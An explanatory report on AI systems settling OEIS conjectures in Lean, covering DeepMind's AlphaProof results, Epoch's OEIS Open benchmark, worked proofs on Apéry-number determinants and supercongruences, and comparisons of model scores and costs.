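| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 26 | 13 |
| 4 | 150 | 75 |
| 5 | 1,082 | 541 |

Cloitre's formula has 2ⁿ⁺¹/n in front instead of 2ⁿ/n, which accounts for the halving. His comment also gives a version with the doubled numbers, which match the OEIS sequence A000629 from k = 1 onwards.

We still need to show why the halves count rankings with ties. Let r(k) be the number of ways to rank k items when ties are allowed. In any such ranking, i of the items are not in first place, where i is between 0 and k − 1. There are C(k,i) ways to choose these items and r(i) ways to rank them among themselves, so r(k) is the sum of C(k,i)·r(i) over all such i. For three items, this gives 1·1 + 3·1 + 3·3 = 13.

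Now let T(k) be the sum of mᵏ/2ᵐ over all m ≥ 0. For k ≥ 1 the m = 0 term is zero, so replacing m by m + 1 shows that T(k) is half the sum of (m+1)ᵏ/2ᵐ. Expanding (m+1)ᵏ turns this into half the sum of C(k,i)·T(i) over i from 0 to k. The i = k term is half of T(k), so moving it to the left and doubling both sides shows that T(k) is the sum of C(k,i)·T(i) over i from 0 to k − 1. The ranking numbers r(k) follow the same rule, but T starts at 2 and r starts at 1, so T(k) is always twice r(k).

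The argument works for every k, so it also covers Cloitre's general conjecture once that conjecture's error term is corrected. Values of m close to n have to be treated separately because the geometric series converges slowly there, but the factor 1/2ᵐ makes those terms tiny. DeepMind's agent proved only the version that stops at 541/n⁵, and proving the general version takes little more work.

Which argument is better depends on what one wants from a proof. Telescoping suits a formula that is already known, since it needs only algebra and one estimate, but it would not have helped anyone find the formula. Tsoukalas and colleagues similarly think that identifying the formula was a good part of the work, and that the proof then validates that intuition and saves people some potentially tedious steps.

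### Determinants built from the Apéry numbers

The other written-out proof concerns the numbers 1, 5, 73, 1445, 33001, ..., which the OEIS describes as the Apéry numbers associated with zeta(3). Zeta(3) is the sum 1 + 1/2³ + 1/3³ + ..., and Roger Apéry used these numbers in the 1970s to prove that it is irrational. The m-th one, counting from 0, is

s(m) = sum of C(m,k)²·C(m+k,k)² over k from 0 to m.

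For m = 2, the sum is 1 + 36 + 36 = 73.

OEIS's *A228143* arranges them in square tables. The table for n has n + 1 rows and columns, numbered from 0, with s(i+j) in row i and column j. The term a(n) is the table's determinant, a single number computed from its entries. For a table of two rows, one multiplies along the two diagonals and subtracts, so the table with rows 1, 5 and 5, 73 gives

a(1) = 1·73 − 5·5 = 48.

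The table for n = 2 has rows 1, 5, 73 and 5, 73, 1445 and 73, 1445, 33001. Subtracting 5 times the top row from the middle one, and 73 times the top row from the bottom one, does not change the determinant. It leaves 0, 48, 1080 and 0, 1080, 27672, so

a(2) = 48·27672 − 1080² = 161856.

On 22 April 2018, Bala added a conjecture about the series that has these determinants as its coefficients, A(x) = 1 + 48x + 161856x² + .... Replacing x by x/3 divides the coefficient of xⁿ by 3ⁿ, which gives

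A(x/3) = 1 + 16x + 17984x² + 1444542464x³ + ...

Bala conjectured that the eighth root of this series has only integer coefficients, and he had checked the coefficients up to x³⁰. Most series don't have this property. The eighth root of 1 + x, for example, starts 1 + x/8 − 7x²/128, and its denominators keep growing.

### Taking the eighth root

It is easiest to start from the end of the proof, which explains what the rest is for. Suppose that every coefficient of A(x/3) after the initial 1 is divisible by 16. Then A(x/3) = 1 + 16Y for some series Y with integer coefficients and no constant term. The proof looks for an eighth root of the form 1 + 2X, where X is also a series without a constant term. Multiplying out gives

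(1 + 2X)⁸ = 1 + 16X + 112X² + 448X³ + 1120X⁴ + 1792X⁵ + 1792X⁶ + 1024X⁷ + 256X⁸.

All the coefficients after the first are divisible by 16. Setting this equal to 1 + 16Y and dividing by 16 leaves

X + 7X² + 28X³ + 70X⁴ + 112X⁵ + 112X⁶ + 64X⁷ + 16X⁸ = Y.

We can now find the coefficients of X one at a time. Since X has no constant term, the coefficient of xⁿ in X² and higher powers depends only on coefficients of X that we already know. The new coefficient appears only in the X at the front, where it is multiplied by 1. We find it by subtraction, without dividing, so it is an integer.

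Here Y = x + 1124x² + 90283904x³ + .... The first coefficient of X is 1. The next is 1124 − 7·1² = 1117, and the one after that is 90283904 − 14·1·1117 − 28·1³ = 90268238. Doubling them gives the eighth root

1 + 2x + 2234x² + 180536476x³ + ...,

which agrees with the series printed on the OEIS page. As another check, the x² coefficient of its eighth power is 8·2234 + 28·2² = 17984, as it should be.

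All that is left to prove is that a(n) is divisible by 16·3ⁿ whenever n is at least 1.

### The powers of 3 and 4

The proof gets these divisors from the remainders of the Apéry numbers. When divided by 3, the numbers 1, 5, 73, 1445 and 33001 leave remainders 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1. Since 2 and −1 differ by 3, they count as the same remainder, so the pattern is that s(m) has the same remainder as (−1)ᵐ.

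Suppose for the moment that this holds for every m. Then, as far as remainders are concerned, every row of the table is either the top row or its negative. One can add the top row to each odd-numbered row and subtract it from each even-numbered row below it, without changing the determinant. Every entry below the top row is then divisible by 3. For n = 2, the table becomes:

| Row | Entries after the row operations |
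|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 5, 73 |
| 1 (top row added) | 6, 78, 1518 |
| 2 (top row subtracted) | 72, 1440, 32928 |

If every entry in a row is divisible by 3, one can take a factor of 3 out of the determinant. There are n such rows, so 3ⁿ divides a(n). In the example, 161856 is 9 times 17984.

Proving the pattern of remainders takes more work. The terms of s(m) are squares of the products C(m,k)·C(m+k,k), and each product can be rewritten as C(m+k,2k)·C(2k,k). The agent's proof then uses two classical theorems about binomial coefficients and digits. By Kummer's theorem, the number of times 3 divides C(2k,k) is the number of carries in adding k to itself in base 3. Lucas's theorem gives the remainder of a binomial coefficient on division by 3 as a product of small binomial coefficients, one for each base-3 digit.

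If k has a 2 among its base-3 digits, adding k to itself produces a carry, so the term is divisible by 3 and drops out. Otherwise k has only the digits 0 and 1. By Lucas's theorem, each 1 then contributes a factor of C(2,1) = 2 ≡ −1 (mod 3) to C(2k,k). The number of 1s is even exactly when k is even, because every power of 3 is odd, so C(2k,k) ≡ (−1)ᵏ (mod 3). The base-3 digits of 2k are all 0 or 2, so Lucas's theorem gives C(m+k,2k) a remainder of 0 or 1 modulo 3.

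Squaring does not change a 0 or a 1, and it turns (−1)ᵏ into 1. In every case, therefore, the squared product has the same remainder as (−1)ᵏ times the unsquared one. For m = 3, the unsquared products are 1, 12, 30 and 20. The last one belongs to k = 3, and both 20² = 400 and −20 leave a remainder of 1. This lets the proof replace the sum of squares by the alternating sum

C(m,0)·C(m,0) − C(m,1)·C(m+1,1) + C(m,2)·C(m+2,2) − ...,

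which a standard identity evaluates as exactly (−1)ᵐ. With m = 3, it is 1 − 12 + 30 − 20 = −1.

The argument for 4 is much shorter. The number C(2k,k) is even for every k ≥ 1, so the square of the product is divisible by 4. The k = 0 term equals 1, so every Apéry number leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4. Subtracting the top row from all the others makes every entry in those rows divisible by 4, so 4ⁿ divides a(n).

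For n ≥ 2, 4ⁿ is a multiple of 16. For n = 1 it is only 4, but a(1) = 48 is still a multiple of 16. Since 16 and 3ⁿ have no common factor, 16·3ⁿ divides a(n), which completes the proof.

Kummer's and Lucas's theorems both date from the nineteenth century, and row operations are taught in any first linear algebra course. The proofs required choosing these tools and combining them, and above all seeing that divisibility by 16 is enough for an eighth root. A number theorist who worked on the question would probably have found such a proof. Tsoukalas and colleagues doubt that either conjecture had received much attention, but they still see value in being able to guarantee that an expert's conjecture is correct.

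### How close the proof comes to another conjecture

The OEIS page for A228143 also lists the conjecture that a(n)/24ⁿ is always a positive integer. The proof of Bala's conjecture shows that 3ⁿ and 4ⁿ divide a(n), so 12ⁿ does too, but this is still a factor of 2ⁿ short of 24ⁿ.

The same row operations give the factor 8ⁿ, though the supplement does not include this extension. The first Apéry numbers leave remainders 1, 5, 1, 5, 1 when divided by 8. If this pattern continues, and the top row is counted as row 0, one can subtract the top row from each even-numbered row below it and 5 times the top row from each odd-numbered row. Every entry below the top row is then divisible by 8, so 8ⁿ divides a(n).

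The pattern does continue. By Kummer's theorem in base 2, the number of times 2 divides C(2k,k) is the number of 1s in the binary form of k. If k has two or more 1s, the square of C(2k,k) is divisible by 16 and the term does not affect the remainder. Apart from k = 0, this leaves only the powers of 2. For k = 2ⁱ, the term leaves a remainder of 4 if C(m+k,2k) is odd and 0 if it is even. Lucas's theorem shows that it is odd exactly when the binary digits of m for 2ⁱ and 2ⁱ⁺¹ differ. From right to left, the digits of m eventually become all leading zeros, so the number of changes between neighbouring digits is odd when m ends in 1 and even when it ends in 0. The remainder of s(m) is therefore 5 for odd m and 1 for even m.

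Together with the powers of 3, this shows that a(n)/24ⁿ is always an integer. For n = 1 and n = 2, the quotients are 48/24 = 2 and 161856/576 = 281. Proving the full conjecture would also require showing that the determinants are positive, which takes a different kind of argument because a number's remainder doesn't determine its sign.

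## Which kinds of conjecture were proved

Tsoukalas and colleagues name only two of their 44 conjectures, A051293 and A228143. They do not break the rest down by kind or report whether any were disproved. The best guide to the others is the appendix to Adamczewski's paper, which describes 100 conjectures that two of Anthropic's Claude models later settled, starting from the same 492 Lean statements. Those 100 include both A051293 and A228143. Nobody has published how many of the other 42 are among them.

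The list covers the 100 conjectures that cost the most to settle, out of the 153 that the two models settled. The 53 left out probably include the easiest problems and many of the faulty statements. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote a short statement of each conjecture and a summary of its proof. The grouping below is this report's, because Adamczewski does not sort the conjectures by kind. Some conjectures could go in more than one row.

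| Kind of claim | Proved | Disproved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainders, divisibility and whole-number values | 23 | 3 | 26 |
| Formulas, recurrences and particular values | 17 | 1 | 18 |
| Primes, and exact lists of numbers with a property | 11 | 6 | 17 |
| Limits and long-run growth | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Existence or representation of numbers | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Inequalities and bounds | 6 | 1 | 7 |
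| Other | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 74 | 23 | 97 |

The table omits three conjectures whose Lean statements are faulty. One is Karttunen's A379240. Another, A383466, concerns the largest number of regions into which n pentagrams can divide the plane. Its Lean version contains no pentagrams and defines the number of regions so that it can't exceed the conjectured maximum. The third, A145062, is about whether a sequence matches one in a published figure, but its Lean version defines the figure's sequence as a copy of the other.

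The two conjectures DeepMind named are about divisibility and long-run growth, but two are too few to show whether its 44 had the same mix. If they did, about ten would be disproofs, although Tsoukalas and colleagues call all 44 proofs.

### Remainders and divisibility

Bala proposed 16 of the 26 conjectures in the largest group. Ten of the 16 are supercongruences, which state that two terms of a sequence differ by a multiple of a surprisingly high power of a prime. One of these, from 2022, concerns A141057. This sequence counts the words made of three blocks of n letters, using the letters a, b and c, in which every block is a rearrangement of the first. There are three such words for n = 1 (aaa, bbb and ccc) and 111,753 for n = 5. These counts differ by 111,750, which is 894 times 5³.

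In this case, a block with i a's, j b's and k c's can be arranged in N = 5!/(i!j!k!) ways, so it accounts for N³ words. Unless the block uses only one letter, N is a multiple of 5, so N³ is a multiple of 125. The only other words are the three that repeat a single letter, which match the three words for n = 1.

Longer blocks are harder because the number of arrangements is not always a multiple of 5. For example, five a's and five b's have 252 arrangements. The proof subtracts the two arrangements of one a and one b, which leaves 250, again a multiple of 125. To do this for every power of every prime from 5 upwards, the model had to prove a sharper theorem about binomial coefficients. The run cost $39. Four of Bala's other supercongruences cost between $103 and $130 each, the most in the appendix.

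One of the ten supercongruence conjectures is false. For A361713, Bala conjectured in 2023 that a(pʳ) and a(pʳ⁻¹) differ by a multiple of p⁴ʳ⁺¹ for every prime p ≥ 7 and every r ≥ 2. With p = 7 and r = 6, the difference is divisible by 7²⁴ but not by 7²⁵. The counterexample uses the terms with indices 16,807 and 117,649, which are far beyond the range of any ordinary table of numbers this large.

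Other proofs in this group are short enough to give almost in full. The terms of A211417 are

a(n) = (30n)!·n! / ((15n)!·(10n)!·(6n)!),

which mathematicians already knew to be whole numbers. Bala conjectured in 2025 that 30n − 1 always divides a(n). For n = 1 this is clear, because 29 is a prime that divides 30! but none of the factorials below the line.

The general proof counts prime factors. By Legendre's formula, the number of times a prime p divides N! is the sum of ⌊N/q⌋ over the powers q = p, p², p³ and so on. Each power q therefore contributes

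⌊30n/q⌋ + ⌊n/q⌋ − ⌊15n/q⌋ − ⌊10n/q⌋ − ⌊6n/q⌋

to the number of times p divides a(n). This is never negative, which is why a(n) is a whole number. The proof has to show that it is at least 1 whenever q divides 30n − 1.

Only the remainder s when n is divided by q matters, because 30 + 1 = 15 + 10 + 6. If q divides 30n − 1, then 30s = jq + 1 for some j below 30. Any common factor of j and 30 must divide 1, so j is 1, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 or 29. The expression becomes j − ⌊j/2⌋ − ⌊j/3⌋ − ⌊j/5⌋, which equals 1 in all eight cases; for example, j = 7 gives 7 − 3 − 2 − 1 = 1.

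This proof cost $5. At least five others in the group also use Legendre's formula.

### Formulas and counts

A conjectured formula is often a claim that two descriptions give the same numbers. A028859 counts the words of length n in the digits 0, 1 and 2 with no two 0s in a row. In 2020 Gus Wiseman conjectured that it also counts certain sequences of n + 1 positive integers. The values in each sequence must be exactly 1, 2, ..., m for some m, and a term may be smaller than a later one only if the two are adjacent. For n = 2, the eight words are all the two-digit words except 00, and the eight sequences are 111, 121, 211, 212, 221, 231, 312 and 321.

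The proof shows that both counts follow the same rule. A word starts either with a 1 or 2, or with a 0 followed by a 1 or 2. After that, any valid word can follow, so

a(n) = 2a(n−1) + 2a(n−2).

If one of Wiseman's sequences does not start with an increase, its first term is either the maximum of the remaining terms or one more than that maximum, which again gives two choices. If it starts with an increase, the second term must be one more than the first, and there are two choices for the first. The counts therefore follow the same recurrence and start with the same values, 1 and 3. The proof cost $11.

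Modular arithmetic was enough to prove Chai Wah Wu's 2019 conjecture on A248802. The sequence gives the smallest prime factor of 2^(2ⁿ+2) + 3. For n = 2 the number is 2⁶ + 3 = 67, which is prime, and Wu conjectured that every tenth term after a(2) is also 67. The remainders of powers of 2 on division by 67 repeat every 66 steps, and from n = 1 on, the remainders of 2ⁿ on division by 66 repeat every ten. So 67 also divides the numbers for n = 12, 22 and so on. A finite check of the same kind shows that no smaller prime divides any of these numbers.

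Some conjectures in this group involve only finitely many cases. In A340592, the prime factors of n are written side by side to form a number, and the nth term is the remainder when that number is divided by n. J. M. Bergot and Robert Israel conjectured in 2021 that 28,749 is the first composite n for which the remainder is 0. Its prime factors are 3, 7, 37 and 37, and 373,737 is 13 times 28,749. The proof checks every smaller composite number. An ordinary program could do the same almost instantly, so the main work was getting Lean's kernel to accept the calculation.

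### Limits and bounds

The n-th term of A386660, a(n), is the sum of the remainders from dividing each binomial coefficient C(n,k) by 2ᵏ, for k from 1 to n. In 2025 Paul Hanna conjectured that the n-th root of a(n) approaches a limit, which he estimated as 1.7086.

The proof estimates the largest remainders. Apart from the first few values of k, C(n,k) is larger than 2ᵏ until k is about 0.773n, and smaller after that. The remainder is less than 2ᵏ before this point, a bound that grows with k, and equals C(n,k) after it, which shrinks. The largest remainders are therefore close to the crossing point, and they are roughly 2 to the power 0.773n, or 1.7086ⁿ. The sum has n terms, so it is at most n times its largest one, and this factor doesn't affect the limit because the n-th root of n approaches 1. This confirms the limit and gives an equation for its exact value.

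Aspen Meissner's 2025 conjecture on A048153 looks just as simple, but its proof needed much more advanced tools. The term a(n) is the sum of the remainders when 1², 2², ..., n² are divided by n. For n = 7 the remainders are 1, 4, 2, 2, 4, 1 and 0, so a(7) = 14. Meissner conjectured that a(n) is at most (n² − 1)/2, rounded down.

The proof compares this sum with the corresponding sum for −1², −2², ..., −n². For n = 7, the negative squares leave remainders 6, 3, 5, 5, 3, 6 and 0, which add up to 28. The two sums together are at most n(n−1), because the remainders of k² and −k² add up to n or 0, and for k = n they add up to 0. If the sum for the squares is never the larger of the two, then a(n) is at most n(n−1)/2, which is within Meissner's bound.

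The hard part is proving that the squares never have the larger sum. The model did this in a run that cost $86, using Gauss sums and Dirichlet L-series. These tools from analytic number theory are much more advanced than the methods in DeepMind's two written-out proofs.

### How the false conjectures failed

Several false conjectures were tests for primes that give correct answers for a very long run of numbers before failing. In A064169, the term a(m) is the numerator minus the denominator of 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m, written in lowest terms. Amiram Eldar and Thomas Ordowski conjectured in 2019 that, for n > 2, n divides a(n−2) exactly when n is prime. For example, when n = 7, the sum up to 1/5 is 137/60, so a(5) = 137 − 60 = 77, which is divisible by 7.

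The test fails at 283,686,649, which is 16,843², and the same number refutes a related conjecture on A309391. The prime 16,843 is a Wolstenholme prime. For any prime p ≥ 5, the numerator of 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/(p−1) is divisible by p², but for a Wolstenholme prime it is divisible by p³. Petros Hadjicostas's 2020 test on A335023 fails at 1093², and 1093 is also exceptional because its square divides 2¹⁰⁹² − 1. Trying every number in order would find such failures slowly, but a number theorist might think of testing the squares of exceptional primes first.

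A counterexample can be hard to find and still easy to check. In 2015 Sun made a conjecture about the sum of 1/(d+k)ˢ over all divisors d of n. For any fixed k and s, he conjectured, different values of n give sums with different fractional parts, and none of the sums is a whole number. With k = 31 and s = 1, the divisors of 5 give

1/32 + 1/36,

and the divisors of 1,829, which are 1, 31, 59 and 1,829, give

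1/32 + 1/62 + 1/90 + 1/1860.

The last three fractions add up to 1/36, so the two sums are equal. This disproof cost $25.

The counterexample leaves open whether one of the sums can be a whole number. Several other disproofs refute only part of what a contributor conjectured. On A261876, Sun conjectured in 2016 that every positive integer is a sum of four squares x² + y² + z² + w² with z > 0 and yz(5x² + 7y² + 9z²) also a square. He also described exactly which integers have only one such representation. The model found one that his description omits, 69,383, whose only representation has x = 187, y = 147, z = 6 and w = 113. The description is therefore wrong, but the more interesting claim, that every positive integer has a representation, may still be true.

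Reed Kelly claimed in 2006 that half the terms of A120424, a variant of the Fibonacci sequence, are even in the long run, and that infinitely many pairs of neighbouring terms differ by 1. The proof shows that these claims can't both be true, but it doesn't show which is false.

### Sun's share

Sun proposed 11 of the 97 conjectures in the table, and probably a twelfth, A226163, on determinants. That is about 12 percent, although he proposed 37 percent of the full set. If his conjectures had the same success rate as everyone else's, about 36 of the 97 would be his. The missing 53 could change this, because a false conjecture with a small counterexample can be very easy to settle. But about 45 of them would have to be his to bring his share of all 153 up to 37 percent. His share of DeepMind's 44 is unknown, and neither of the two named conjectures is his.

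The models disproved seven of Sun's 11 conjectures and proved four. Two of the proofs show only that one of Sun's conjectures would imply certain well-known ones. The other two, of A189286 and A228304, concern whole-number values and remainders. The table therefore contains no proof that every large number has a representation of the kind Sun proposed.

A single number can refute such a conjecture. In A303639, for example, Sun conjectured in 2018 that every integer above 1 is the sum of two squares and two binomial coefficients of a certain form, but 800,322,180 is not. Proving a conjecture of this type requires ruling out exceptions among infinitely many numbers. When primes are involved, this usually requires knowing more about their distribution than current methods can establish.

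Existence is much easier to prove when the objects can be built step by step. Nobody knows how to build primes with prescribed sums this way, but the method works for A224515. Alex Ratushnyak conjectured in 2013 that every odd square is the "exclusive or" of k² and (k+1)² for some k. This operation compares two numbers in binary and puts a 1 wherever their digits differ. For example, 16 and 25 are 10000 and 11001, which give 01001, or 9. The proof builds k one binary digit at a time, starting from the right, and then corrects the result if it is out of range.

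### Conjectures that remained open

Adamczewski told the SeqFan list that Epoch's runs had settled 160 of the 492 Lean statements by late August 2026. Even if none of DeepMind's 42 unnamed results were among those 160, 290 statements would have remained unsettled. Adamczewski's appendix covers only settled statements, but some of them show why related conjectures on the same OEIS pages are so hard. These related conjectures may not all be among the 492.

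Sun's 2014 conjectures on A236566 include the claim that every odd number above 61 can be written as 2p + q, where p and q are prime and the (p+2)-th prime is the smaller member of a twin pair (two primes that differ by 2). The model proved, at a cost of $3, that this claim would imply the twin prime conjecture that there are infinitely many such pairs.

The argument resembles Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. If there were only finitely many twin prime pairs, only finitely many primes p could appear in these sums. The product of all these primes and 21 is an odd number N. By Sun's conjecture, N equals 2p + q, where p is one of these primes and q is also prime. Since p divides both N and 2p, it also divides q, so q = p and N = 3p. This is impossible because N is at least 21p. Sun's conjecture therefore implies the twin prime conjecture.

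A309132 has a similar obstacle. Ordowski conjectured in 2019 that, for n > 1, a(n) = 1 exactly when n is prime, and that this is equivalent to the Agoh–Giuga conjecture. Under the Agoh–Giuga conjecture, n is prime exactly when 1ⁿ⁻¹ + 2ⁿ⁻¹ + ... + (n−1)ⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of n − 1 on division by n. For a prime n, each of the n − 1 terms leaves a remainder of 1, so the sum leaves n − 1. The difficulty is showing that this never happens for a composite n. The model proved the equivalence, at a cost of $23, but did not prove the Agoh–Giuga conjecture itself.

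These two results count as settled because the Lean files stated the implication and the equivalence. If a file had stated the underlying conjecture instead, the same argument would not have counted. Adamczewski considers this a limitation of his benchmark, since mathematicians would often treat a proof that a conjecture implies a famous open problem as the final result on that conjecture.

A proved conjecture can also leave the value of a term unknown. A053576 gives the smallest number whose Euler totient (the count of smaller positive integers that share no factor with it) is divisible by 2ⁿ. Charles Greathouse conjectured in 2013 that for n = 2³³ this number is F = 2^(2³³) + 1 if F is prime, and 2^(2³³+1) if it is not. The model proved this for $6. Finding the value would require determining whether F, which has about 2.6 billion digits, is prime.

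## Trying the same conjectures with general-purpose models

By 24 August 2026, general-purpose language models had settled 160 of the 492 statements, compared with the 44 that DeepMind reported in May. Adamczewski gave this total in his message to the SeqFan list, and it covers all his runs for Epoch AI's OEIS Open benchmark. The models had only a few ordinary tools and a fixed budget, without AlphaProof or an evolutionary search.

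### The setup

The basic agent is a loop in which the model gives a command, reads the output and uses it to choose the next step. The model has a command line, a text editor and a tool that reports the remaining time and money. From the command line it can run Lean with Mathlib, the computer algebra system SageMath, and Python with several mathematics packages. It can prove either the conjecture or its negation, and it continues until it succeeds or reaches a limit, which is usually the spending cap but can also be 72 hours of working time.

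Adamczewski ran three models once on each of the 492 statements, with a cap of $50 per statement. On the random sample of 100, called OEIS Open Lite, he raised the cap to $200 and added two newer models. The training data of all five models ended before DeepMind published its proofs, and the models had no network access, so they could not have copied the proofs.

Earlier benchmarks of open problems mostly require an object that a program can test, such as a graph or an algorithm. If no such object exists, nobody can solve the task. OEIS Open requires a Lean proof instead, so a model can get credit for disproving a false conjecture.

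### Scores and costs

These are the results on the full set. The last column is a rough upper limit that assumes every failed attempt used its whole $50.

| Model | Settled | Average cost of a settled conjecture | Cost per settled conjecture, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 147 (30%) | $10 | $130 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 128 (26%) | $6 | $150 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | about 108 (22%) | $9 | $190 |

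The recount with Comparator lowered the first total to 144. On Lite, with the larger budget, Claude Fable 5 settled 44 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol 43 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash 29 percent. Fable 5 and Sol, the newest models in the study, scored only a few points higher than the previous generation. With 100 conjectures and one attempt at each, part of that lead could be luck.

The models largely settled the same conjectures. Opus 4.8 settled 147 of the 160, so the other runs added only 13. Opus must therefore also have settled at least 115 of GPT-5.5's roughly 128.

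About half of the conjectures that the three older models settled on Lite were disproved. In Adamczewski's appendix, only 24 of the 100 results are disproofs, but the appendix leaves out the 53 cheapest results, which cost about $3 or less each. If even 40 percent of all 153 conjectures that the two Claude models settled were disproved, 37 of those 53 results would be disproofs. Cheap disproofs are the least reliable part of the total because they can come from faulty Lean statements as well as from small counterexamples.

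### What a larger budget buys

Adamczewski recorded how much each run had spent when it settled its conjecture. He used these figures to estimate how many conjectures the model would have settled under any lower spending cap. The share settled grows log-linearly, rising by roughly ten percentage points each time the cap is multiplied by ten. The estimate is imperfect because the models have information about their budget and might work differently with a smaller one.

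Ten percentage points of 492 is about 49 conjectures. On this trend, a model that settles 30 percent at $50 would settle about 20 percent at $5. Raising the budget from $5 to $50 per conjecture means spending up to $45 more on each of the roughly 394 still unsettled, or about $360 for each additional success. Raising it from $50 to $500 would settle about another 49, at up to $3,200 each.

The trend also roughly fits the average costs in the table. If the share rose by ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in cost, reaching 30 percent at $50, it would be zero at 5 cents. Costs spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 5 cents and $50 average about $7.

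The pattern may arise because the conjectures differ enormously in difficulty, with similar numbers in each tenfold range of cost. The curves show no clear plateau up to $200, but the pattern may not continue beyond that. Some of the remaining statements would imply famous open problems, and spending ten times as much may not help with those at all.

Six results in the appendix cost more than $50. They must come from Fable 5's runs on Lite, because Opus 4.8's runs on the full set could not cost that much. Five are proofs, one of Meissner's bound and four of Bala's supercongruences. The sixth, which cost $56, disproves a 2013 conjecture by Sun about A232616.

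In that sequence, a(n) is the smallest m for which the numbers 2ᵏ − k, with k from 1 to m, leave every possible remainder on division by n. For n = 3, the first four numbers are 1, 2, 5 and 12, which leave remainders 1, 2, 2 and 0, so a(3) = 4. Sun conjectured that a(n) is always less than 2(p − 1), where p is the n-th prime. For n = 3 this limit is 8. The conjecture fails for n = 550,172, because the remainder 63,945 does not appear for any k below 17,135,927, which is already above the limit.

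Since Lite is a random sample, Adamczewski estimates that the best models would settle about 216 of the 492 conjectures with $200 each. The sampling error is around five percentage points, so the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 190 to 240.

### Access to papers and a more elaborate agent

Two variations on the basic agent made no measurable difference on Lite. In one, the models could search the source files of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. The other used a ready-made agent, DeepAgent, which can delegate work to copies of itself, save notes for later and keep a to-do list. It also has a longer prompt with more instructions on how to work. Across all three versions, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored between 36 and 41 percent, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 28 or 29 percent.

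In a sample this small, chance could hide a difference of a few points, but a large benefit would probably have shown up. The papers may have added little because the models could already apply the standard methods and because hardly anyone had written about these conjectures. Reading the papers also uses up part of the budget.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, September 2026), a benchmark of harder problems, nevertheless gave models both the papers and DeepAgent, in case newer models can make better use of them.

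### How many of DeepMind's 44 the models settled again

Claude proved both of the conjectures that DeepMind named. Proving Cloitre's formula for A051293 cost $33, and proving Bala's conjecture on A228143 cost $23. It is not known how many of the other 42 the models also settled. The combined total is between 160, if they settled all of them, and 202, if they settled none. It is probably closer to 160, given how much the models' own results overlap. DeepMind's released proofs and Epoch's are both public, so comparing the files would determine the total almost completely.

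The new proofs of the two named conjectures differ from DeepMind's. For A051293, Claude's proof starts the same way as DeepMind's but then derives the coefficients from the sums of mᵏ/2ᵐ, whereas DeepMind's confirms them by telescoping.

The two proofs for A228143 differ mainly in how they take the eighth root. Claude's proof uses the binomial series

(1 + X)^(1/8) = 1 + X/8 − 7X²/128 + ...

The coefficient of Xᵏ has a power of 2 as its denominator, at most 2⁴ᵏ⁻¹. Since X is 16 times a series with integer coefficients, Xᵏ has a factor of 16ᵏ = 2⁴ᵏ, which cancels the denominator.

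### Whether the simpler agent is better

Adamczewski points out that his minimal agent settled more than three times as many conjectures as AlphaProof Nexus. He connects this with the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods built on human ideas about how to solve a problem. On this view, it may be better to give a model simple tools and let it decide how to use them.

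Part of the gap comes from how the two teams counted, since the 147 include disproofs and results on unreviewed statements. Comparing only proofs is fairer. The appendix lists 76, two of which rest on the faulty statements for A383466 and A145062. At most nine of the rest came from Fable 5 alone, which leaves Opus 4.8 with at least 65. Its total would fall to DeepMind's 44 only if 21 of those 65 also rested on faulty statements. That is unlikely, so Opus 4.8 probably proved more, though perhaps not three times as many.

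It is harder to tell whether the simpler design explains the better results, because some of the models were also newer. DeepMind's agent used Gemini 3.1 Pro, released on 19 February 2026. GPT-5.5 followed on 23 April and Opus 4.8 on 28 May, a week after DeepMind's preprint. Two or three months is a long time at the current pace of improvement. Even so, Gemini 3.5 Flash, from Google's cheaper line of models, settled more than twice as many conjectures as DeepMind's full-featured agent.

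The tools differed as well. SageMath and Python are useful for finding counterexamples, such as the one for A340079. There, a(n) is n divided by the greatest common divisor of n and 1 + G, where G is the sum of gcd(k, n) for k from 1 to n. If n is prime, G = 2n − 1, so 1 + G is a multiple of n and a(n) = 1. Ordowski conjectured in 2014 that a(n) = 1 for no other n above 1. But for

n = 3 · 37 · 43 · 42,307 · 116,341 = 23,492,890,653,051,

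G is 26n − 1, so a(n) is again 1. Lean can check this quickly, but a search for such a number is much easier to write in Python. DeepMind's agent worked mainly by editing Lean files and sending goals to AlphaProof.

The budgets look similar, since DeepMind's estimated costs per settled conjecture are close to Opus 4.8's average of $10 and the $47 maximum on the full set. But the spending limit at which DeepMind's agent gave up on an OEIS conjecture is unknown. If it was much lower than $50, a larger budget might have let the agent settle more conjectures.

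The best evidence on agent design comes from the six Erdős problems on which Moalla and colleagues tested their simple agent. With the same Gemini model, it succeeded about as often as the full-featured agent. If the same holds for the OEIS conjectures, most of the difference between 44 and 147 comes from newer models, better tools and looser counting. The elaborate search would then be unnecessary for most conjectures, though it would not hurt the results. DeepAgent's failure to improve the scores does not settle whether the search is needed, because DeepAgent lacks AlphaProof and a ranked database of unfinished proofs.

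A direct test would run Gemini 3.1 Pro in Epoch's simple loop on all 492 statements. At $50 each, that would cost at most $24,600.

### Newer models and harder problems

GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each settled more than a third of the Lite conjectures, but none solved any of the 68 problems in the September benchmark, even with $300 per problem. Bloom had picked these problems from his Erdős problems website for their interest and difficulty, requiring at minimum that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, at an overall cost of roughly $10,000 per solution. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had cost at most $150 per settled OEIS conjecture, so the September problems are much harder.

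Adamczewski and Bloom gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, which show how much the result of a single run depends on luck. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts, but the cost ranged from $47 to $271. It solved two other problems in only one of three attempts. OEIS Open allowed each model one attempt per conjecture on the full set, so some of the failed attempts would probably succeed if repeated. In other cases, the model may have had the right argument but been unable to write it in Lean within the budget.

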